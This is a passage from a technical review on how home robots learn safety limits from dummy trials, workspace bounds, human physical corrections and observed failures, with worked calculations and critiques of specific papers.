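Dummy objects let the robot go past the limit. It can carry water over a sheet of paper instead of coffee over a laptop, and a doll can stand in for the child. Pham and colleagues mention a 2017 experiment in which Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta deliberately crashed a drone into objects to learn which directions were safe to fly in. Dummies work well for learning how the robot and its load move, such as how quickly a full mug can accelerate before it spills, but the robot can't learn from a doll how close is too close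 to a child.

Hard limits on the workspace are another way to limit the harm from mistakes. In *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs, improve the policies of real robot arms with little human help. Before any training, the agents use human feedback to build safety limits, an automatic check for success and an automatic reset. If the arm leaves the permitted region, the trial ends as a failure and the program resets the scene, so the arm can practise without anyone standing by. But because the limits are set before training, the arm learns only how to stay inside them, not where they should be. The reset also works only because the tasks use objects such as pins and blocks, which a program can put back in place. It couldn't undo a burn or a wet keyboard.

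### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose the robot has made 300 trips without an accident. If each trip has the same independent probability $p$ of an accident, the chance of 300 clean trips is $(1-p)^{300}$. The highest $p$ that is still compatible with this record at 95% confidence solves

$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.01$$

So 300 clean trips only rule out accident rates above about 1%. As a rule of thumb, $n$ clean trials bound the rate at roughly $3/n$. A single accident in the 300 trips would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

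By this calculation, the 55 clean trials in the can-pushing simulation are compatible with a violation rate of up to 5.3%. Xiao and colleagues accepted a policy for inserting pins only after 50 consecutive successes, a demanding standard for a task but one compatible with a failure rate of up to 5.8%.

Confirming a limit of 0.1%, which is about what the hot pan requires, would take almost 3,000 clean trips, or two years at four trips a day. Trips with a hot pan while the child is on the floor might happen only once a week, so even 300 of them would take almost six years. Trips past an empty floor don't count towards this total, because the risk is different. Strictly speaking, the count also starts again whenever the robot learns and its policy changes, because the earlier trips are evidence about the old policy.

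The bound on how fast risk can change is valuable because it lets one measurement rule out danger at many nearby positions, which no number of accident-free trips can do alone. If the bound is wrong, though, some of those positions may be dangerous.

### Hazards that give no warning

Some hazards have no near miss that the robot could measure. If a visitor has a nut allergy, a robot that serves food with a spoon from the peanut sauce gets no signal until the visitor reacts, and 300 earlier dinners without allergic guests provide no evidence of the danger. Raw chicken on a gripper is even harder to learn about, since people fall ill hours or days later and the robot cannot connect the illness to the salad it handled with that gripper. In both cases, someone would need to tell the robot about the hazard, or it would need to have learned about it elsewhere.

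Whatever the hazard, a robot needs some information about danger before it starts exploring. Growing a safe set requires a safe starting point, training a safety critic requires recorded failures, and someone has to draw a workspace limit. A person nearby can also warn the robot during the task, for example by catching its arm before the spoon reaches the plate, but only if they notice the hazard in time.

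## Learning constraints from physical corrections

A person can prevent an allergic reaction by stopping a robot's arm before it serves peanuts to someone allergic to them. Whether the robot does better next time depends on how its software uses the correction. Many controllers treat the push as a disturbance, so the arm gives way and then carries on as before. Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, point out that sharing control in this way corrects the current motion but doesn't change the robot's later behaviour.

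*Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) treats a person's push on a robot arm as information about how the robot should move. People rarely push a robot arm for no reason, so the motion after the push is probably better than the one the robot had planned.

### From a push to new weights

The robot scores a trajectory $\xi$ by a weighted sum of features, $\theta\cdot\phi(\xi)$, and has to learn the weights $\theta$. It does this in four steps:

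1. Plan the trajectory $\xi_R$ that scores best under the current weights.
2. When a person pushes with force $a_H$, bend the rest of the plan in the direction of the push. This gives $\xi_H=\xi_R+\mu A^{-1}a_H$, where $\mu$ sets the size of the bend and the matrix $A$ sets its shape.
3. Add up each feature along both trajectories, and move the weights by the difference, multiplied by a learning rate $\alpha$:

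$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta+\alpha\,\big[\phi(\xi_H)-\phi(\xi_R)\big]$$

4. Plan again with the new weights and continue.

The second step is needed because a push acts at one moment, while the features describe the whole trip. Suppose the plan has three movable points between a fixed start and a fixed end. With a simple smoothing matrix for $A$, a push that moves the middle point by 10 cm moves each neighbour by 5 cm.

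Now suppose the push lowers the mug's nearness to the laptop from 0.8 to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, and raises its height from 0.4 to 0.6. With $\alpha=1$, the weight on nearness falls by 0.5, so the robot will keep further from laptops. The weight on height rises by 0.2, so the robot will also carry mugs higher everywhere, although the person may have lifted the arm only because it was easier to move that way. In 2018, the same group proposed updating only one weight per push to limit this side effect.

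### Doubt, sequences and other kinds of feedback

The update gives a single best guess with no measure of how sure the robot should be. Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, replace the learning rate with the gain of a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking an uncertain quantity through noisy measurements. For example, with one weight and measurement noise as large as the initial uncertainty, the first push moves the estimate 1/2 of the way to the value that push implies, the second 1/3 and the third 1/4. Since people may change their minds, an extra noise term can keep the gain from shrinking to zero.

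The filter matters when a push has two possible explanations. If someone pushes the mug away from a laptop beside a table, the simple update teaches the robot to avoid both. The filter can give the robot a confident estimate for the laptop and an uncertain one for the table. The robot can then start its next trip from a place where a correction would show whether to avoid the table too. If no more corrections are coming, it can avoid the table to be safe.

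Li and colleagues deal with pushes that make sense only together. Their example has two robot arms carrying a bag of groceries. A person can move only one arm at a time, so pushing the first away from an obstacle also squeezes the bag, and the person then has to move the second. A robot that interprets each push separately would learn from the first that the person wants to squeeze the bag. Li and colleagues score the whole sequence of $K$ pushes by

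$$D=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\alpha^{K-i}R(\xi_H^i)-\gamma\sum_{i=1}^{K}\|a_H^i\|^2$$

where $R(\xi_H^i)$ is the reward of the trajectory after push $i$. Here $\alpha$ makes earlier trajectories count for less, and $\gamma$ is the price of the person's effort. In remote and in-person user studies, this worked better than interpreting the pushes one by one or looking only at the final trajectory.

*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) combines pushes with full demonstrations and rankings of what the robot has done. If the features are known, the robot can combine the three kinds of evidence with Bayes' rule by multiplying their probabilities. Mehta and Losey instead train a set of neural networks to score what the person did above slightly altered versions of it, so the user can teach a task whose features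 nobody programmed.

All of these methods learn a reward, in which a low weight on nearness to the laptop acts as a penalty. The robot will still move close to the laptop if that saves enough time.

### A push as evidence about a limit

In *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) learn a safety constraint from a person's pushes on the robot. They call their method the first, to their knowledge, to learn safety constraints from human feedback. That seems too broad, since one of their comparison methods is adapted from a 2023 paper by Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek on learning constraints from people's stop signals. Their method is new in learning a constraint from corrections while the robot is working.

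The robot uses model predictive control (MPC), which means that it plans a short stretch ahead, carries out the first action and plans again. It knows the task cost $J$ and how its body moves. The unknown limit is a weighted sum of $r$ features, and a plan is safe if

$$g_\theta(\xi)=\phi_0(\xi)+\theta_1\phi_1(\xi)+\dots+\theta_r\phi_r(\xi)\le 0$$

The planner minimises $B(\xi,\theta)=J(\xi)-\gamma\ln(-g_\theta(\xi))$. The second term grows without bound as the plan approaches the limit, so the robot always stops a little short of it.

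Xie and colleagues make two assumptions about the person, whose true weights are $\theta_H$. The first is that corrections on average point in a direction that lowers $B(\xi,\theta_H)$. Far from the limit, a correction can push towards the goal, but close to the limit it must push towards safety. The second is that the person corrects the robot while its plan is still within their limit. If the robot crosses the limit, the person presses an emergency stop and restarts the robot from a safe place.

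The algorithm learns nothing from emergency stops, a strange omission because a stop is the clearest sign that the robot has gone too far. It also assumes that every push gives information about the safety limit, so a push that only expresses a preference has the same effect as one that protects a laptop.

### Two cuts per correction

The earlier desk example shows what one push can teach. The ideal spot for the mug is at 5, in units of 10 centimetres, the cost is $(x-5)^2$, and the mug must stay short of an unknown limit $T$. Write the constraint as $\theta x-1\le 0$ with $\theta=1/T$, and set $\gamma=1$. If the robot currently believes that $T$ is 4.5, it plans to leave the mug at 4. The person pushes the arm back, and the robot draws two conclusions:

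- At $T=4.5$, the plan was already the best compromise between cost and safety. A push backwards makes sense only if the limit is nearer, so $T$ is at most 4.5.
- The plan was still within the limit, so $T$ is more than 4.

The next guess is about 4.24, because the method takes the midpoint of the remaining range in terms of $\theta$. Only the direction of a push counts, so pushes of 1 centimetre and 20 centimetres in the same direction give the same result. With the weight updates described above, a harder push changes the weights more, and people easily overshoot.

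The hypothesis space, the set of possible values for the $r$ weights, starts as an $r$-dimensional box. Each of the two conclusions permanently removes everything on one side of a flat boundary.

The second conclusion can be wrong if the person is far-sighted. Suppose the real limit is 3.5, and the person pushes when the mug is at 2 because they can see where it is heading. The plan that ends at 4 exceeds the limit, but the robot concludes that $T$ is more than 4 and permanently rules out the true value. The risk is smaller if the constraint covers only the robot's next step, as in one of Xie and colleagues' tests.

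### How many corrections are enough

The first cut always passes through the current guess. If the guess lies near the edge of the remaining set, a correction may remove only a small part of it, so the robot should guess near the middle. The centre of mass is hard to compute in many dimensions. Xie and colleagues instead use the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the set, which standard optimisation software finds quickly.

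They state that each correction then removes at least a fraction $1/r$ of the remaining volume. Suppose all the answers within a distance $\rho$ of some point would satisfy the person. As long as the person keeps correcting, the remaining set always contains this ball, so the corrections must end before the set becomes smaller than the ball. If $V$ is the volume of the starting box and $\tau_r$ the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $r$ dimensions, the number of corrections is at most

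$$K=\left\lceil\frac{\ln\!\big(\tau_r\,\rho^{\,r}/V\big)}{\ln(1-1/r)}\right\rceil$$

For 3 weights, a box of side 2 and a ball of radius 0.1, the box has volume 8 and the ball about 0.0042, a ratio of 0.00052. Dividing the natural logarithm of this ratio, −7.55, by $\ln(2/3)$, which is −0.405, gives 18.6, so at most 19 corrections are needed. Reducing the radius to 0.01 raises the limit only to 36.

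The proof takes the $1/r$ figure from an older paper, but the figure can't be right for two weights. It would mean that each correction removes at least half of the set. A correction that cuts a square along its diagonal leaves a triangle, and a cut through the triangle's centre can leave 5/9 of it. With three weights, a cut through the centre of a tetrahedron leaves at most 58% of it, which is within the 67% that the formula allows.

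In practice, people need far fewer corrections than the bound when there are many weights. One game in the user studies had 20 weights in a box of side 180. Even with a generous radius of 10, the bound is about 1,200 corrections, but players needed about 16. They could stop as soon as the robot behaved well, which requires only the relevant part of the constraint to be right.

### When nothing in the box fits

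Xie and colleagues prove that if the true weights lie outside the starting box, the remaining set shrinks towards the surface of the box as corrections continue. Their program therefore reports that no constraint in the hypothesis space fits if the last guess after $K-1$ corrections is very close to a face of the box. In a simulated pendulum task whose starting box excluded the true weights, the guesses moved to the edge and the program stopped after the seventh correction.

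This guarantees less than their term "certificate" suggests, because the test checks one guess after finitely many corrections, while the theorem describes what happens after infinitely many. A true answer just inside the box would also trigger the test.

More importantly, the proof assumes that some combination of the same features is right but lies outside the box. That assumption fails when a feature is missing. If the person pushes a full mug away from the laptop but lets an empty one pass, and no feature records what is in the mug, no weights can describe the rule. In that case, the program's guesses need not drift towards the edge. The set of remaining answers can't become empty either, because each cut goes through a guess inside the set and always leaves something on the other side. Even random pushes would lead the program to settle on some constraint.

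### Simulated games and a watering pot

Xie and colleagues first tested the method with corrections that a program generated from the true constraint. In the pendulum task, which had two weights, the method needed 11.8 corrections on average, compared with 240 for a method that also fits the size of each push. Picking each guess at random from the remaining set took 11.9 corrections, so the ellipsoid barely reduced the number of corrections here, though it gave steadier results and took less computing time.

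Fifteen students, most of them men, then taught robots in two simulated games and one physical task. In the first game, a drone had to fly through a gate whose position it had not been given. In the second, a robot arm had to put its gripper through a narrow slot. The students corrected both with a keyboard. In the physical task, they pushed a robot arm by hand as it carried a watering pot past a sink and poured water into the sink.

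| Task | Trials per person | Success rate | Corrections in a successful trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone through a gate | 10 | 89.3% | 15.7 |
| Simulated arm through a slot | 10 | 89.3% | 16.5 |
| Physical arm with a watering pot | 5 | 84.0% | 6.9 |

Teaching a physical robot with seven pushes is impressive, particularly since the participants were new to the task and most had no experience with robot hardware. But a pouring trial counted as a success if more than 50 grams of water ended up in the sink, regardless of how much the robot spilled elsewhere. The learned constraint also applied only to the robot's pose and did not account for the water.

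The drone learned less than its success rate suggests. All the targets were higher than the gate, so players mostly corrected the drone near the gate's top edge, and the learned limit matched only that edge. The drone would fail if a target were below the gate. The same problem arises with the wall socket that no mopping path comes near, but here the robot's own behaviour determines which part of the limit people teach it.

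Most failed trials came from pushes in the wrong direction. One player pushed the drone up by mistake at the start and never managed to fix its course, as expected, since the method can't restore an answer once it has cut it. Xie and colleagues suggest loosening each cut slightly or screening out unlikely corrections, but they tested neither.

### When people step in

In the pendulum tests, the program corrected the robot only when it came close to the true limit. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied how people correct a robot in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*. Sixty participants each watched a robot arm place coloured shapes into matching holes 64 times, and could grab the arm at any time. Half had a competent robot that would have succeeded on its own in 75% of trials, and the other half had one that would have succeeded in 25%.

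The team also varied how easy the motion was to read. A *legible* motion exaggerates its direction so that an observer can guess the goal early, a *predictable* one takes the efficient path, and an *illegible* one first heads for the wrong goals. They expected people to trust the competent robot and therefore to correct it later and miss more of its mistakes. The opposite happened:

| | Competent robot | Incompetent robot |
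|---|---|---|
| Failures that people did not correct | 2.8% | 11.3% |
| Successes that people corrected anyway | 9.8% | 2.0% |
| Path left at the first correction (legible or predictable motion) | 14–16% | 4–5% |

Wang and colleagues suggest that people expect more of a competent robot and step in at the first sign of trouble, but are more lenient with a clumsy one. Legibility did not significantly affect how many corrections people missed or gave unnecessarily. Participants missed more corrections in the first half of the session than in the second, so a family's corrections may be least reliable when a robot is new and has the most to learn.

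Corrections therefore often come very late. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, analysed 3,585 corrections from 120 people doing the same task. Only 6.5% came in the first 70% of the robot's path, and about three-quarters in the last tenth. This could be a problem for a method that needs people to correct the robot before it crosses the limit. However, nothing bad happens in this task until the robot lets go of the shape. People would probably intervene sooner if the robot were holding a mug of coffee over a keyboard, but neither study included a hazard.

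The 2026 team also trained a network to predict when people would intervene, using seven features of the robot's motion. The network's predictions were better than those of the usual model, in which people become more likely to intervene as the path becomes less efficient. Whether the arm was moving straight towards the goal mattered most in the later part of the path. Leaving out the distance to the goal improved the predictions. People seem to react more to how the robot is moving than to how far it has left to go.

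The timing of a correction also helped to identify which hole the person had in mind as soon as they grasped the arm, unless the correction came very late. Timing didn't help to work out exactly which positions were acceptable, because the place where people let go already showed that. There is therefore little evidence so far that timing helps in learning a precise limit.

Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, used 876 of these corrections to learn how people value each moment of a trip. The method turns every correction into two sets of comparisons. Before the person steps in, each moment counts as slightly worse than the one before it. Afterwards, each moment of the corrected path counts as better than the corresponding moment of the path the robot had planned. The first set best predicted when someone would step in, with an average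 error of about a second, while the second was good at identifying the goal. Combining them worked well for both tasks, including for people whose data the method had not seen. Nobody has yet used these learned values to change what a robot does.

### What a robot can learn from silence

If the robot carries the mug past the laptop at 20 centimetres and nobody corrects the robot, that could mean 20 centimetres is fine. Some earlier methods count a missing correction as approval. Xie and colleagues' algorithm learns only from corrections, so it can't mistake inattention for approval, but it also learns nothing from trips that people watched and accepted.

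Wang and colleagues advise relying less on silence, meaning the absence of a correction, when the robot is competent. They report that 7.1% of uncorrected trials were failures for the competent robot, compared with 4.1% for the incompetent one. These figures don't match their own rates of missed and needless corrections. The competent robot was going to fail in 25% of trials, and people missed 2.8% of those failures, or 0.7% of all trials. They also left 90.2% of its successes uncorrected, or about 68% of all trials. Failures should therefore make up about 1% of its uncorrected trials. The same calculation gives 26% for the incompetent robot. If the other rates are right, the advice should be reversed, because silence is weaker evidence of success when the robot often makes mistakes.

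How much a robot in a home can learn from a trip without a correction also depends on whether anyone is watching. Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that passing 20 centimetres from a laptop is acceptable or not, and that a person who is watching corrects 89% of unacceptable passes and no acceptable ones. After one silent trip with a person watching, the chance that the pass is unacceptable falls from 50% to 10%, and after two it is about 1%. If someone is watching on only one trip in five and the robot can't tell which, one silent trip lowers the chance only to 45%, and it takes about 20 silent trips to reach 2%. If a wet laptop is fifty times worse than a detour, 2% is the level at which the robot should stop avoiding the space.

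Even that assumes each missing correction is independent evidence. Someone who overlooks the danger once may overlook it every time, and a person who thinks the hot pan is cold won't intervene when it passes the child.

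## Telling safety corrections from preference corrections

Suppose someone pushes the robot's arm so that the mug passes 40 centimetres from the laptop instead of 20. The person may want to protect the laptop no matter how long the task takes, or may just like the extra space and would give it up when in a hurry.

### Two formulas for one push

Say the close route takes 8 seconds and the wide one 10. Let $T(\xi)$ be the duration of a route $\xi$, $d(\xi)$ its smallest distance from the laptop in centimetres, and $u$ the urgency of the task, which is 1 on an ordinary day. Let $n(\xi)$ be 1 if the route comes closer than 40 centimetres and 0 otherwise. The robot can store the push as a preference with weight $w$, or as a constraint:

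$$\text{preference:}\quad \min_\xi\; u\,T(\xi)+w\,n(\xi)$$

$$\text{constraint:}\quad \min_\xi\; u\,T(\xi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(\xi)\ge 40$$

On an ordinary day, the preference formula selects the wide route for any $w$ above 2, because $8+w$ is then more than 10. The constraint formula does too, so either one explains the push. They differ when time matters more. With $w=5$, the preference formula gives $8u+5$ for the close route and $10u$ for the wide one. A robot that stored a preference therefore takes the close route once $u$ exceeds 2.5, while one that stored a constraint never takes it.

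The push gives only a lower bound on $w$, because someone who would accept a delay of at most 3 seconds pushes the arm in the same way as someone who would accept an hour. A constraint corresponds to an infinite $w$, so no number of corrections can prove one. Corrections can only show that $w$ is high enough to justify the detours the person has accepted so far.

Most methods decide in advance whether a correction expresses a safety constraint or a preference. The weight updates of Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues treat every push as a preference, while the cutting algorithm of Xie and colleagues treats every push as a constraint. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, store each takeover as a set of comparisons in which the person's motion is preferred to the robot's plan, whatever the reason for the takeover. *Learning Human Preferences Over Robot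 Behavior as Soft Planning Constraints* (2024) separates hard constraints from soft ones, but assumes that the robot already knows the hard ones and learns only the rest. *Text2Interaction* (2024) takes preferences from users' instructions and keeps a separate safety shield. This division works for limits that a designer can foresee, such as not hitting people, but not for one family's rule about a laptop. Mehta and Losey concede that without limits set by designers, they can't guarantee that their robot will learn behaviour that is safe around people.

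### What each mistake costs

A preference stored as a constraint blocks tasks, as in the first section, where a suitcase stopped the coffee delivery. Repeated mistakes add up. Twenty pushes that only express preferences would create twenty forbidden regions, which may leave no route through a small kitchen.

A constraint stored as a preference causes no trouble until a task is urgent enough to override it. The family might watch a hundred wide trips before the first close one, so they have little chance to notice the mistake before then. The robot also moves fastest on urgent trips, when coffee spills most easily.

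The rule from the first section for weighing missed hazards against false alarms also applies here. Suppose an undelivered coffee is as bad as ten detours, a wet laptop is as bad as fifty, and one close pass in fifty ends in a spill. A close pass is then as bad as one detour on average, so the robot should store a constraint only if it is more than $10/(10+1)$, or 91%, sure that the person meant one. If the robot is carrying a hot pan instead, and one close pass in fifty causes a burn as bad as a thousand detours, a close pass is as bad as 20 detours on average and the threshold falls to 33%.

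Both thresholds fall further if the robot asks for permission when it has no other route. A mistaken constraint then causes only an interruption. If an interruption is as bad as one detour, the thresholds are 50% for the laptop and about 5% for the pan. This is a good reason to store doubtful corrections as constraints that a person can lift, as long as someone is around to answer.

### Corrections that cost the person something

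The most useful evidence is whether the person still corrects the robot when the detour is costly, because this is where the two explanations predict different behaviour. Suppose one correction in five reflects a constraint. A guest's bags now make the wide route a minute longer, and the person pushes the mug away from the laptop anyway. Assume that someone with a constraint would do this with probability 0.9, and someone with a preference with probability 0.2. The probability of a constraint becomes

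$$\frac{0.2\times 0.9}{0.2\times 0.9+0.8\times 0.2}\approx 0.53$$

A second costly correction raises it to 0.84. That is enough to store a constraint about the pan, but not one about the laptop unless the robot can ask for permission.

If the detour took only two seconds, people with a preference would correct the robot almost as often as people enforcing a safety constraint, say 80% of the time, and one correction would raise the probability of a constraint only from 20% to 22%. An uncorrected pass can be more informative. If the person watches the robot take the close route to save a minute and does nothing, the probability of a constraint falls to 3%. But if people watch only one trip in five, as in the previous section's example, an uncorrected pass lowers it only to 18%.

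The figure of 0.84 also assumes that the person knows how much longer the corrected route takes. Someone who doesn't realise that the wide route takes an extra minute isn't knowingly accepting a delay, so their second push adds little evidence to the first. The robot should therefore announce the delay before the person decides.

### The same correction in other tasks

Someone with a safety constraint would keep the mug away from the laptop in every task, but so would someone with a strong enough preference. Demonstrations have the same ambiguity. Seeing the same correction across tasks mainly rules out reasons tied to one task, such as wanting the coffee to arrive from the left.

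The distance at which people stop pushing could be more revealing. Suppose that each extra centimetre of clearance costs $c$ seconds, and that being at distance $d$ from the laptop bothers the person by $w/d$. The best compromise between the two is

$$d=\sqrt{w/c}$$

If the room is so cramped that the penalty for each centimetre of clearance is four times as large, the preferred distance halves, from 40 to 20 centimetres. Someone with a constraint would still stop at 40. A robot could look for this difference without knowing $w$, but it would have to know the penalty per centimetre.

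### Timing, force and the emergency stop

People often take over for reasons unrelated to danger. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised simulated robots through about 2,000 trajectories in three tasks, and in every task each of them tended to step in when progress had stalled. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) reports similar explanations from operators. Novices reacted to clear signs such as the robot stopping, and one experienced operator intervened because of inefficient navigation. In these corrections, the person is only helping with the task, not expressing a constraint or a lasting preference. In *Q-OIL*, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections.

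An early correction doesn't necessarily indicate danger, because its timing depends on what the person can see. Jiang and colleagues showed operators the robot's planned path in a headset so that they could step in before an error. In a cooking task, operators took over when the planned path missed a carrot. The preview helped with teaching tasks, raising one type of policy's average success rate to 70%, compared with 44% under an earlier correction method. But it also makes harmless corrections come early. The studies of correction timing in the previous section don't show whether early corrections indicate danger either, because nothing in their task could cause damage.

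A person may push hard because they are alarmed, because they are strong or because the arm is stiff. Xie and colleagues ignore force, which avoids misreading it but also discards any useful information it carries. A robot could compare each push with the same person's usual pushes, though how well this would work is unknown.

The emergency stop is more informative because it ends the trip. Someone who presses it gives up the whole delivery, which is more than they would give up with any other correction, so in the formulas above $w$ must be larger than the value of the coffee. But a person may also press it because the robot has got stuck or startled them.

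### Reasons and questions

A spoken reason for a correction can identify the hazard. "The coffee could spill on the keyboard" implies that the robot may carry an empty mug over it, which a physical push can't show. But "not so close" fits a safety constraint and a preference equally well, and even "never" doesn't reliably indicate a constraint, because people use the word loosely.

In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), 12 people corrected a robot arm through language and demonstrations. The method learned what they wanted and kept performing well afterwards, while the comparison methods got worse as they picked up irrelevant features. But the method still outputs a reward, so it represents even a correction meant as an absolute prohibition as a weight in that reward.

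Robots can also ask people questions. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) generates questions about features that the demonstrations leave unclear, such as whether someone who ignored a feature really doesn't care about it. People answer by guiding the arm through another demonstration. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses a coffee task with four objectives: keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and stay away from the laptop and the person. Staying close to the table seems like a preference and staying away from the person seems like a safety concern, but a single reward combines all four objectives.

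To separate constraints from preferences, the robot's question should state the delay, such as "Going round takes two minutes longer. Should I still do it?" A "yes" shows that $w$ is more than 120 without anyone having to wait. The robot could then ask whether any delay would justify the close route. It should trust an answer less than a correction that made the person wait, because answering takes little effort, and someone who says "yes" in the evening may wave the robot past the laptop the next morning. Another member of the household may give a different answer.

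### Margins that grade severity

Some methods at least distinguish bad behaviour from much worse behaviour. Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, start from the usual model of comparisons, in which people prefer the trajectory with the higher reward, with some randomness. This model has no way to express how much better one trajectory is, so they add a margin $m$:

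$$P(\tau_i\succ\tau_j)=\frac{e^{\beta\bar r_i-m}}{e^{\beta\bar r_i-m}+e^{\beta\bar r_j}}$$

$\bar r_i$ is the average reward per step of trajectory $i$, and $\beta$ represents how consistently people choose. With $\beta=1$ and no margin, a reward gap of 1 gives a 73% probability of preferring the better trajectory. With a margin of 3, the same gap gives only 12%, so the learner must widen the gap to 4 to return to 73%.

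The method works as follows:

1. Sort the trajectories into groups, such as good, bad and very bad.
2. State how the gaps between the groups compare, for example that the gap from bad to very bad is four times the gap from good to bad.
3. Give every feature a penalty weight and a switch that turns the penalty on or off. Repeatedly change one of them at random, keep changes that explain the rankings better, and occasionally keep one that doesn't.
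4. Adjust the margins until the learned rewards reproduce the stated gaps.

In a simulated navigation task, the penalty was 10 for entering one region and 100 for entering another. With 60 trajectories in each group, the method identified both regions even without margins, and adding margins brought the learned penalties closer to the true ones. In two simulated locomotion tasks with a forbidden zone, it located the zone's edge with mean squared errors of 0.07 and 0.20, compared with 70 and 103 for the method of Gaurav and colleagues. However, the new method had an advantage in this comparison because it was given 100 trajectories labelled as bad.

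The learned penalties are still finite. Each step in the navigation task carries a penalty of 1, so the robot would enter the worse region for one step if that saved more than about 100 steps. The switch records whether a feature carries a penalty, but not whether that penalty can be traded off against other goals. A family could treat any penalty above some level as a constraint, but the method can't find that level. The researchers also didn't test the method on human judgements. They took all the trajectories from trained policies and assumed a ratio between the gaps that matched the true rewards.

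### Corrections that fit no known feature

The robot may also be wrong about what the push concerned. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, check this by asking whether the person pushed efficiently. The robot works out how the push changed the features it knows about, then computes the smallest push $u^*$ that would have changed them in the same way. Its confidence in its interpretation of the actual push $u_H$ is

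$$\hat\beta=\frac{k}{2\big(\|u_H\|^2-\|u^*\|^2\big)}$$

where $k$ is the number of directions in which the person can push. Suppose $k=3$ and the robot knows only about height above the table. A push of 2 newtons down and 10 sideways lowers the arm no more than 2 newtons straight down would. Then $\|u_H\|^2$ is 104, $\|u^*\|^2$ is 4 and $\hat\beta$ is 0.015, so the person probably cared about something other than height. With only half a newton sideways, $\hat\beta$ is 6. The robot compares this value with those of pushes whose purpose it knows, and changes its weights less when the push seems unrelated to any known feature.

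In a study with 12 people, the method reduced unintended learning when participants corrected something the robot had no feature for. When the robot did have the feature, the method did about as well as one that always treats the push as reliable.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues call this measure situational confidence and extend it to demonstrations in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020). Twelve people moved a cup of coffee while keeping it away from their bodies, but the robot had no feature for distance from the person. From one starting point, the robot correctly had low confidence in every explanation. From another, some paths also avoided a laptop, and the robot confidently concluded from such a path that the person wanted to protect the laptop.

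Even when the measure works, it shows which feature a push concerns but not how strongly the person cares about it. Someone who likes cups close to the table and someone who is worried about damage to the laptop can both push efficiently and get the same high value. A low value is still useful because it shows that the robot should ask before storing anything.

### An experiment to measure the difference

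A limited search of robotics preprints found no study that directly measures whether people mean a correction as a constraint or a preference, though research on drivers who take over from automated cars may include one. Bobu and colleagues' user studies can't show which one participants meant, because the researchers told them what to correct and showed them the desired path.

An experiment could assign the answer and then test whether corrections reveal it:

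1. Tell half the participants that they lose their whole bonus if the mug ever passes within 40 centimetres of a laptop. Tell the other half that each close pass costs them a small fixed sum.
2. Let a robot make many trips on which the detour adds between 2 seconds and 2 minutes. Participants may leave when the trips are over, so delays cost them their own time.
3. Record whether they correct the robot, where they stop pushing, how early and how hard they push, what they say, and whether they use the emergency stop.
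4. Calculate how often each group corrects the robot at each delay, and test the resulting update on new participants.
5. Repeat the trips in people's homes without assigned rules, and compare the robot's conclusions with what the residents say in separate interviews.

*CRED* (2026) designs environments in which people's choices between trajectories reveal more about their reward, and its method might help to choose the delays. The fourth step would replace the invented figures of 0.9 and 0.2 with measured ones. Estimating a rate near 0.2 to within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence takes about 62 people making one decision each, and a rate near 0.9 takes about 35. If the rates were 0.7 and 0.5, the robot would need nine corrections made despite a delay, instead of two, to reach a probability of 0.84.

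## Turning observed failures into safety rules

When nobody corrects the robot in time, the accident itself can still teach it something. Suppose the robot carries a tall glass of water on a tray, brakes at a doorway, and the glass tips over. The family wants to prevent a repeat, and not only with this glass. Getting from the accident to a rule takes six steps:

1. Detect that something went wrong, and when.
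2. Explain the cause.
3. Work out which other situations share that cause.
4. Write the rule in a form that a program can check.
5. Check it against existing rules and past successful runs.
6. Ask a person to approve it.

Learning a safety rule from a failure means explaining a single event, unlike mining rules from ordinary recordings. Several rules can fit that event. If a robot had an accident because it moved a top-heavy glass too quickly, at least three rules would have prevented it: "never lift this glass", "move top-heavy objects slowly" and "never carry glass". Most research covers only one or two of the six steps in turning a failure into a safety rule.

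### Detecting and explaining the failure

Liu, Bahety and Song (2023), in *REFLECT*, turned a robot's recordings into text from which a language model, GPT-4, could explain failures. The text has three levels:

- For every moment, a list of the objects in view, their states and positions, and any sound, such as something dropping.
- Captions for key moments only, when the scene changes, a sound starts or stops, or the robot finishes a subgoal.
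- A description of the scene at the end of each subgoal, such as "put pot in sink".

GPT-4 first checks whether the robot achieved each subgoal. If one failed, it must explain the cause from the captions up to that point. If every subgoal succeeded but the task failed, it looks for a mistake in the plan. In one example, the robot tried to put a pot on the stove when the pot was no longer in its gripper, and GPT-4 inferred that the robot had dropped it eight seconds earlier.

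The team tested this on RoboFail, a set of 100 simulated failures and 30 real ones, which they staged by steering a robot arm in a toy kitchen. Human judges found the explanation correct and informative for 88% of the simulated failures in which a step went wrong, and for 11 of the 16 real ones (8 without sound). In simulation, where the system knew the true state of every object, the robot's new plans completed the task after 79% of these simulated failures with an explanation and 42% without.

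REFLECT could probably use the crash to determine that the glass fell at the doorway, but its text doesn't include how hard the robot braked. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that REFLECT is less effective for failures of low-level control, and a glass tipping during braking is such a failure.

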